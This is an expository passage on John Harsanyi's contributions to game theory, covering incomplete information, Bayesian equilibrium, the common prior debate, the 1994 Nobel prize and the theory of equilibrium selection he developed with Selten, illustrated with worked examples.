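These solutions require the players to know one another's utilities. In the $100 example, A could not work out B's risk limit without knowing about the square root. Harsanyi first tackled this problem in 1957, during his semester at the Cowles Foundation, in the bargaining paper he published in 1962. He presented a general solution at a Princeton conference in April 1965 and revised it after a workshop in Jerusalem that autumn, where he discussed it with Selten and the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. He published it in three parts in 1967 and 1968.

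Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, illustrated the problem with two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs. It also depends on what the first firm thinks the second believes about the first's costs, on what it thinks the second thinks the first believes, and so on without end. If we describe beliefs by probabilities, each level after the first is a probability distribution over the possible distributions at the level below. The number of beliefs also grows with the number of players. With ten players, each has nine beliefs at the first level and 81 at the second.

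Harsanyi's way out was to replace the game with another that theorists already knew how to analyse:

1. List the possible types of each player. A type is a full description of what a player knows privately, including the player's payoffs and beliefs about the others.
2. Add a chance move at the start, which draws a type for every player from a single probability distribution. All the players know this distribution, the common prior.
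3. Tell each player only their own type. The player then uses Bayes's rule to find the probabilities of the others' types: the prior probability of a combination of types, divided by the prior probability of the player's own type.
4. Look for a set of strategies in which every type of every player maximises its expected payoff, given its beliefs and what the other players' types would do. This is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

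The new game resembles poker, in which players don't know one another's hands but can calculate the odds because they know the deck and the rules. Harsanyi replaced players' uncertainty about the game itself with uncertainty about the outcome of a chance move within a game, which made Nash's equilibrium applicable.

Players may also be ignorant of things other than payoffs, such as which strategies an opponent has. Harsanyi showed that payoffs can represent these cases too. If a player doesn't know whether an enemy has a weapon, we can treat the weapon as always available and give the types of enemy that lack it such a low payoff for using it that they never would.

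Gul (1997) uses a die in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists* to show how one distribution generates every level of belief. Two gamblers must bet on whether a hidden roll is high (4, 5 or 6) or low (1, 2 or 3). The first learns whether the number is even, and the second learns whether it is prime. Suppose the roll is 2. The first gambler knows only that it is 2, 4 or 6, so she gives "high" a probability of two thirds. She also knows there is a one in three chance that the second gambler has learned the number is prime. He would then be considering 2, 3 and 5, and would give "high" a probability of only one third. If she sees him bet on low, she infers that the number is prime. The only even prime is 2, so she bets on low too, even though her original information favored high.

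### An entry game

A firm is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, already serves. The incumbent is tough with probability *p* and weak otherwise, and only the incumbent knows which. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0. If it enters, the incumbent chooses between fighting and accommodating it:

| | Incumbent fights | Incumbent accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| **Tough incumbent's payoff** | 2 | 1 |
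| **Weak incumbent's payoff** | −1 | 1 |
| **Entrant's payoff** | −2 | 2 |

Once entry has occurred, a tough incumbent does best by fighting and a weak one by accommodating. The entrant's expected payoff from entering is therefore −2*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 4*p*. It enters if *p* is below one half, stays out if *p* is above one half, and is indifferent at exactly one half. These strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. (When *p* is below one half there is another, in which a weak incumbent's empty threat to fight keeps the entrant out. Selten's refinement of equilibrium removes it.)

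The entrant uses Bayes's rule to revise *p* when it gets new information, and this can change its decision. Suppose *p* is 0.4, so the entrant would enter. It then finds a leaked report of a kind that exists for 90 per cent of tough incumbents and 30 per cent of weak ones. The probability that the incumbent is tough rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.18), or two thirds. The entrant would now lose two thirds of a unit on average by entering, so it stays out.

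The incumbent doesn't control a leak. If the evidence were something the incumbent chose to do, such as building a large factory, a weak incumbent might copy a tough one to seem tough. Arrow describes this kind of concealment, in which a player who knows that an action would reveal their type can take the same action whatever their type is. The entrant then learns nothing from the factory. We can use Harsanyi's method to work out when such a bluff is worth its cost.

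### Arms control and economics

The method had an early use in the Cold War. From 1966 to 1968, Harsanyi and Selten were consultants to an arms-control project funded by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Harold Kuhn, a Princeton mathematician, had started the project at Mathematica, a consulting company. Games with incomplete information were a main topic because neither superpower knew exactly what weapons the other had or how much it would give up, and each might learn something about the other from its offers.

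Harsanyi's view of disarmament followed the logic of a game without binding agreements. He told d'Aspremont and Hammond that there may be a moral duty to disarm if it can be done safely, perhaps only by mutual agreement, but that it would have been crazy for the United States to disarm alone.

Economists were slower to take up the method. According to Gul, Harsanyi had already resolved difficulties that appear in several famous papers of the 1970s on markets where one side knows more than the other. Michael Spence, who studied how workers signal their ability to employers, looked for an interpretation of the probabilities in his model. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz, who studied insurance, were unsure which idea of equilibrium to use. In the 1980s Harsanyi's method became standard in the study of competition between firms.

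A sealed-bid auction illustrates the method. Two people bid for a painting, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each knows their own value for the painting, meaning what it is worth to them, and thinks the other's value is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. If the other person bids half their value, a bid of *b* dollars (up to $50) wins with probability 2*b*/100. Someone who values the painting at *v* then expects to gain (*v* − *b*) × 2*b*/100, which is greatest when *b* is half of *v*. So both bidding half their value is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

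William Vickrey had analysed auctions in a similar way before Harsanyi's papers appeared. Gul explains that Harsanyi's advance was to argue that every problem of unequal information could take this form. Arrow lists bank runs and strikes among the later applications. Strikes are puzzling if both sides know everything, since they could foresee the settlement and save the cost of the dispute. They make more sense if the union doesn't know how much the firm can afford, because a firm that really is short of money may endure a strike to prove it. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* gives the example of a government that wants to deregulate a firm whose costs only the managers know.

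### Why would anyone toss a coin?

In 1973 Harsanyi used incomplete information to solve an older puzzle. Some games have an equilibrium only if the players choose at random, which game theorists call using mixed strategies. Suppose a driver can pay $4 to park or risk a $20 fine, and a warden spends $1 worth of effort to check a car and earns $5 for catching someone who hasn't paid. If the driver always paid, the warden would never check, and then the driver would stop paying. In the only equilibrium, the driver parks without paying 20 per cent of the time, and the warden checks 20 per cent of the time.

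At those odds, the driver expects to lose $4 either way and has no reason to randomise, let alone with a probability of exactly 20 per cent. The warden is equally indifferent. Harsanyi thought this indifference could make such equilibria unstable, as he explained in the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published. Others doubted that anyone makes decisions by tossing coins.

Harsanyi's answer was that payoffs always vary a little for reasons that only the person concerned can see. Skipping payment might be worth up to 10 cents more to a driver in a hurry, and checking might be worth up to 10 cents more to a bored warden. If every amount in that range is equally likely, then in the new equilibrium the driver skips payment on the 18.4 per cent of days when the hurry is greatest, and the warden checks on the 20.4 per cent of days when the boredom is greatest. With variations of up to 1 cent,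 the figures are 19.8 and 20.0 per cent.

Neither player tosses a coin. Except in borderline cases, each has a definite reason for their choice, which looks random only to the other player. Harsanyi proved that, for almost all games, the players' behaviour approaches the original mixed strategies as the variations in their payoffs shrink to zero. His result removes the need to assume that players randomise deliberately, though it does assume that they have estimated the odds correctly.

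### Must the players share a prior?

In Harsanyi's theory, my type includes my beliefs about your type, which includes your beliefs about mine, and it isn't obvious that such types can exist. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that they can. Under mild mathematical conditions, they constructed a set of types that represents every infinite sequence of beliefs about beliefs whose levels don't contradict one another. Many of these sequences could not have come from a common prior, so the assumption of a common prior needs a separate justification.

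Harsanyi argued in defence that people's beliefs differ because they have different information. Before the chance move they all have the same information, so they should all have the same beliefs. Aumann named this view the Harsanyi doctrine.

Aumann proved a surprising consequence of the doctrine in 1976. If two people have a common prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge (both know them, both know that they both know them, and so on), then those probabilities must be equal. Suppose instead it is common knowledge that I think the incumbent is tough with probability 0.6 and you think 0.3. I would happily pay you $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if the incumbent is tough, and each of us would expect to gain $15. With a common prior, I would learn something about your information from your willingness to sell, you would learn something about mine from my willingness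 to buy, and our probabilities could not remain different. Yet people do bet against each other, often knowing that they disagree.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let people have their own utilities but not their own probabilities, when the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person. Harsanyi at least treated the two alike, since his account of utility comparisons also tried to explain why people differ. But that doesn't justify a common prior, because upbringing may teach two people to draw different conclusions from the same evidence, as well as give them different evidence.

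Gul raised another objection in 1998. In most applications, there was never a time before the players learned their types. A firm doesn't start out ignorant of its own costs, and Harsanyi had called this feature of his model unrealistic. If the earlier stage is a fiction, Gul argued, we have no reason to insist that everyone had the same beliefs there. Aumann replied that the assumption can be stated in terms of the players' present beliefs, and several economists had already shown how. Roughly, a common prior exists exactly when it could never be common knowledge that all the players expect to profit from a bet with one another. This gives the assumption a clear meaning without the fictional stage, but it doesn't show that rational people must satisfy it.

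The common prior is therefore better understood as a modelling choice than as a requirement of rationality. One reason to keep it is that it stops economists from explaining any behaviour they like by inventing a suitable difference of opinion. But other restrictions could also limit such explanations. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, which builds on Morris's work, disputes the claim that "anything can happen" without a common prior.

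Harsanyi's method also works without the assumption. He discussed games with inconsistent beliefs in the third part of his paper, and Selten had suggested a version of the model that covers them, in which each type is a separate player. Defining a Bayesian Nash equilibrium requires only each type's beliefs, whatever their source. In the entry game, the entrant still enters when its own estimate of *p* is below one half, even if the incumbent thinks that estimate is wrong.

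## What was the 1994 Nobel prize for?

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences divided the 1994 economics prize equally between Harsanyi, Nash and Selten, "for their pioneering analysis of equilibria in the theory of non-cooperative games". The citation, which the Nobel Foundation gives in *Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel 1994*, covers Harsanyi's papers on incomplete information but not his utilitarianism or most of his work on bargaining, which belongs to cooperative theory. In *Ekonomipriset till spelteoretiker*, Mäler, Persson and Weibull (1994) told Swedish economists that the non-cooperative branch mattered because it had become a methodological core of large parts of their subject.

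In his Nobel Prize presentation speech, Karl-Göran Mäler described what each laureate had contributed. Nash supplied the concept of equilibrium and proved that every game with a finite number of players and strategies has at least one, provided that players may choose at random. Harsanyi extended the analysis to players who lack information about one another. His types turn such a game into an ordinary one, so Nash's proof applies to it too. Selten worked on games in which players move one after another and can make threats.

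### Empty threats

Suppose everyone knows that the incumbent in the entry game is weak, so it gets −1 by fighting an entrant and 1 by accommodating one. In one Nash equilibrium, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates it. In another, the incumbent plans to fight any entrant, so the entrant stays out. Neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone, because the entrant would lose 2 by entering and the incumbent loses nothing by planning to fight if nobody enters. But if the entrant did enter, the incumbent would do worse by carrying out its threat than by accommodating.

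In 1965 Selten proposed a condition, subgame perfection, that excludes the second equilibrium. It requires the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every part of the game that could stand as a game by itself, including parts they don't expect to reach. Once entry has occurred, accommodating is better than fighting, so the threat to fight doesn't meet the condition. Gul explains that theorists had assumed that a table of strategies and payoffs contained everything relevant about a game, even one played over time. Economists had also supposed that a firm could keep rivals out by charging low prices, without asking why a rival should expect prices to stay low after it entered.

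Some games have no suitable parts to examine separately, often because a player doesn't know what has happened earlier. Selten proposed a second test for these games in 1975, in which every player makes mistakes with a tiny probability. If the entrant enters by mistake one time in a hundred, planning to fight lowers the incumbent's average payoff by 0.02, so the incumbent does better to drop the plan. An equilibrium passes if it is the limit of equilibria with such mistakes as the probability of a mistake shrinks to zero.

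### One theory for choices, games and morals

Many games still have several equilibria after Selten's tests. This was a serious problem for Harsanyi because of the aim he had set out in his 1977 book, *Rational Behavior and Bargaining Equilibrium in Games and Social Situations*. According to Weymark's *Harsanyi, John Charles*, he wanted a single account of rational behaviour that would give determinate answers in individual decisions, games and morals. He already had rules for individual decisions, where a person maximises expected utility, and for morals, where an impartial judge maximises average utility, but he had no general way to choose between equilibria in games.

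The gap also weakened the case for equilibrium itself. Nash had argued that a rational prediction should be unique, that the players should be able to use it, and that no player who knows it should have a reason to depart from it. Only an equilibrium can meet the last requirement. But *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme 2002) points out that it is hard to see how the prediction can be unique if the game has several equilibria.

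Bargaining shows how serious the problem of multiple equilibria can be. Nash had suggested explaining binding agreements by modelling the negotiations as a non-cooperative game, and Harsanyi came to support this programme. Suppose two people each write down a demand for part of $100. They get what they asked for if the demands add up to no more than $100, and nothing otherwise. Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly $100 is an equilibrium, including $50 and $50 or $90 and $10. Without a way to choose between these equilibria, the model can't predict how the two people will divide the money, any more than the textbooks Harsanyi had read in Sydney could.

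### Stag or hare?

Harsanyi and Selten worked on the problem for 18 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Americans, German Win Nobel in Economics* (1994), and published *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* in 1988. Their theory had to select exactly one equilibrium in every game, using only the game's mathematical structure and not the players' history or habits.

This restriction can leave both players worse off. Suppose two friends want to meet at a café. Each gets 3 from meeting at their own favourite, 1 from meeting at the other's favourite, and 0 if they miss each other. Meeting at either café is an equilibrium, but the friends are in symmetric positions, so the theory can't select an equilibrium that favours one of them. It must select a third, in which each goes to their own favourite three quarters of the time. They then meet only three times in eight, and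 each gets 0.75 on average. If one friend always gave way, that friend would get 1 and the other would get 3.

When equilibria differ in more than the players' names, the book compares them in two ways. Two hunters can each go after a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare:

| | Second hunter: stag | Second hunter: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **First hunter: hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

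Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Payoff dominance selects stag, the equilibrium that is better for everyone. Risk dominance selects the equilibrium that is safer when the players don't know which to expect. If a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *q*, her expected payoff is 9*q* from stag and 8*q* + 7(1 − *q*), or 7 + *q*, from hare. Stag is the better choice only if *q* is above 7/8, so hare is much safer.

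To find the risk-dominant equilibrium in a game of this size, we take each equilibrium and multiply the amounts the two players would lose by departing from it alone. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 7 × 7 = 49 for hare, so hare is risk-dominant. The resemblance to Nash's bargaining rule is deliberate. In a bargaining game where nobody gains unless everyone names the same agreement, the theory selects the agreement with the largest product of gains.

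### The tracing procedure

Larger games need a more elaborate method, which Harsanyi had published in 1975. He regarded this tracing procedure as a mathematical model of how rational players come to coordinate their choices. It works as follows:

1. Start with a rough belief about what each player will do.
2. Find each player's best plan given those beliefs. The plans usually don't fit the beliefs.
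3. Give a little weight to the plans the others have now made and the rest to the initial beliefs, and find the best plans again.
4. Raise the weight on the actual plans gradually to 100 per cent, letting players switch whenever another plan becomes better. At the end, each plan is a best reply to the others, so the plans form an equilibrium.

Suppose Ann is at first 95 per cent sure that Bob will hunt stag, while Bob thinks Ann is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. Ann plans to hunt stag, which she values at 8.55, against 7.95 for hare. Bob plans to hunt hare, which he values at 7.5, against 4.5 for stag. As Ann gives more weight to Bob's actual plan, stag becomes less attractive to her, and she switches to hare when the weight reaches about 8 per cent. Bob would not have switched to stag until he gave Ann's original plan a weight of 75 per cent, so they both end up hunting hare.

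To test for risk dominance, Harsanyi and Selten derived the players' initial beliefs from their uncertainty about each other. Bob doesn't know what probability Ann assigns to stag being the solution, so he treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Since she would hunt stag only if her probability were above 7/8, he thinks there is a 1/8 chance that she will. Ann reasons the same way about Bob, so both plan to hunt hare from the start and never switch.

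Sometimes two players switch strategies at the same moment, and the path forks. Harsanyi dealt with this by adding a small payoff term that rewards randomising, then shrinking it to zero. In 1991, Schanuel and colleagues found difficulties in his construction but showed that it works, with minor exceptions that don't affect the result.

### Second thoughts

In their 1988 book, Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance, so their theory selects the equilibrium in which the hunters hunt stag. They assumed that rational players could rely on one another to act in their common interest, but they were uneasy about this assumption.

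Aumann argued that the hunters couldn't settle the matter by talking. Ann wants Bob to hunt stag whatever she intends to do, because his choosing stag raises her payoff from 0 to 9 if she hunts stag and from 7 to 8 if she hunts hare. Bob therefore learns nothing from her promise to hunt stag. Harsanyi and Selten conceded in a postscript that "free communication among the players in itself might not help", and that anyone who wanted payoff dominance would have to build it into the definition of rationality.

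Harsanyi later dropped payoff dominance. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy. It uses these measures to estimate the probability that each equilibrium will emerge, and selects the most probable. The new theory looks for the least risky equilibrium, which for the two hunters is hare. It also compares all the equilibria at once. The old pairwise comparisons could run in a circle, with A safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A. The tracing procedure has only a minor role in this paper and in a companion paper on incomplete information.

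Later research supports the change for games like the stag hunt. In 1993 Hans Carlsson and van Damme studied players who observe their payoffs with a slight error. To apply their idea here, let hare be worth *x* to each hunter when both hunt it and *x* + 1 to a lone hare hunter. In the table, *x* is 7. If *x* is above 8, hare is best whatever the other hunter does. A hunter who estimates *x* at just under 8 must allow for an even chance that the other's estimate is higher and that the other will hunt hare, so she hunts hare too. The same reasoning then applies to slightly lower estimates, and so on down to 4. Both therefore hunt hare when *x* is 7. This argument relies on incomplete information, Harsanyi's most successful idea, and counts against the criterion that he and Selten had preferred.

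Models of learning also favor hare. In a large population of hare hunters, hunting stag becomes the better choice only when more than seven eighths have switched to it, whereas in a population of stag hunters, hunting hare becomes the better choice once more than one eighth have switched. Occasional experiments by individual hunters are therefore much more likely to upset the stag equilibrium.

With more than two players, the 1988 definition of risk dominance and Carlsson and van Damme's approach can select different equilibria. Suppose three hunters each choose stag or hare. A stag hunter gets 1 if all three hunt stag and 0 otherwise, while a hare hunter always gets 0.35. Stag is risk-dominant by the 1988 definition, but Carlsson and van Damme's approach selects hare.

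Henk Norde and colleagues found a more general obstacle in 1996. It seems reasonable to require that if some players are certain to follow a theory's recommendations, its recommendations to the rest should stay the same. Norde and colleagues proved that a theory that meets this requirement, recommends something in every game and has a lone player maximise their payoff must allow every Nash equilibrium. This is because any equilibrium of a game can be part of the only equilibrium of some larger game. The theory would have to allow stag because of one larger game and hare because of another. Any theory that selects a single equilibrium must therefore violate at least one of these plausible principles, and so must Selten's refinements.

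Selection theories also have trouble describing what people do. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports an experiment in which payoff dominance and risk dominance favoured the same equilibrium, yet only half the subjects chose the strategy that leads to it. This doesn't refute Harsanyi and Selten, who were describing ideally rational players, but it makes their theory less useful for prediction. The theory also predicts less well because it excludes history. Drivers know which side of the road to use because of local custom, and nothing in the mathematics of the game distinguishes left from right. No selection theory has won general acceptance, and economists usually narrow down the equilibria with refinements or with facts about the case at hand.

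### The prize and after

Harsanyi learned of the prize by telephone at 4:45 one morning in October 1994. He told the Los Angeles Times he had thought the call was about either a friend's bad accident or the Nobel. The newspaper also reported praise for his "significant contributions to the foundations of welfare economics", but the prize citation does not mention that work.

Speaking for all three winners at the banquet in December, Harsanyi (1994), in *Banquet speech*, recalled that reviewers of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book had predicted a revolution in economics. Yet game theory found few practical uses in its first thirty years, and one distinguished university library filed the book under "Games and Physical Exercises". He blamed game theorists for focusing too much on cooperative games, his own main subject until the early 1960s. He said these predictions had gradually been coming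 true since about 1975. At the Nobel seminar two days earlier, which Kuhn and colleagues published, Kuhn had also attributed the delay to the theory being too mathematical for most economists and to its early funding coming mainly from the American military. Harsanyi's explanation is incomplete without Kuhn's, since economists took years to notice even the non-cooperative tools that Harsanyi had published by 1968.

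Warsh (2026), in *18. Twenty-Five Years After the Coup*, reports "internal commotion" at the Academy over recognising game theory for the first time. The Academy appointed a committee in 1994 to study the future of the economics prize and later limited how long members could serve on the prize committee.

Harsanyi was pleased to share the prize with Nash, on whose results he and Selten had built. In 1996 he told d'Aspremont and Hammond that he also considered his work on Nash's bargaining solution and his generalisation of the Shapley value worthwhile, though the Academy had not singled them out.

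Harsanyi had retired from Berkeley in 1990 but continued his research. The Hungarian Academy of Sciences made him an honorary member in 1995, 45 years after he fled the country, and he was president of the Society for Social Choice and Welfare in 1996–97. He was writing another book when the prize was announced, and in June 1996 he still hoped to return to it but had not found time. Alzheimer's disease later ended his research, and Weymark's list of his works includes no book after the one he wrote with Selten. He died in Berkeley on 9 August 2000.
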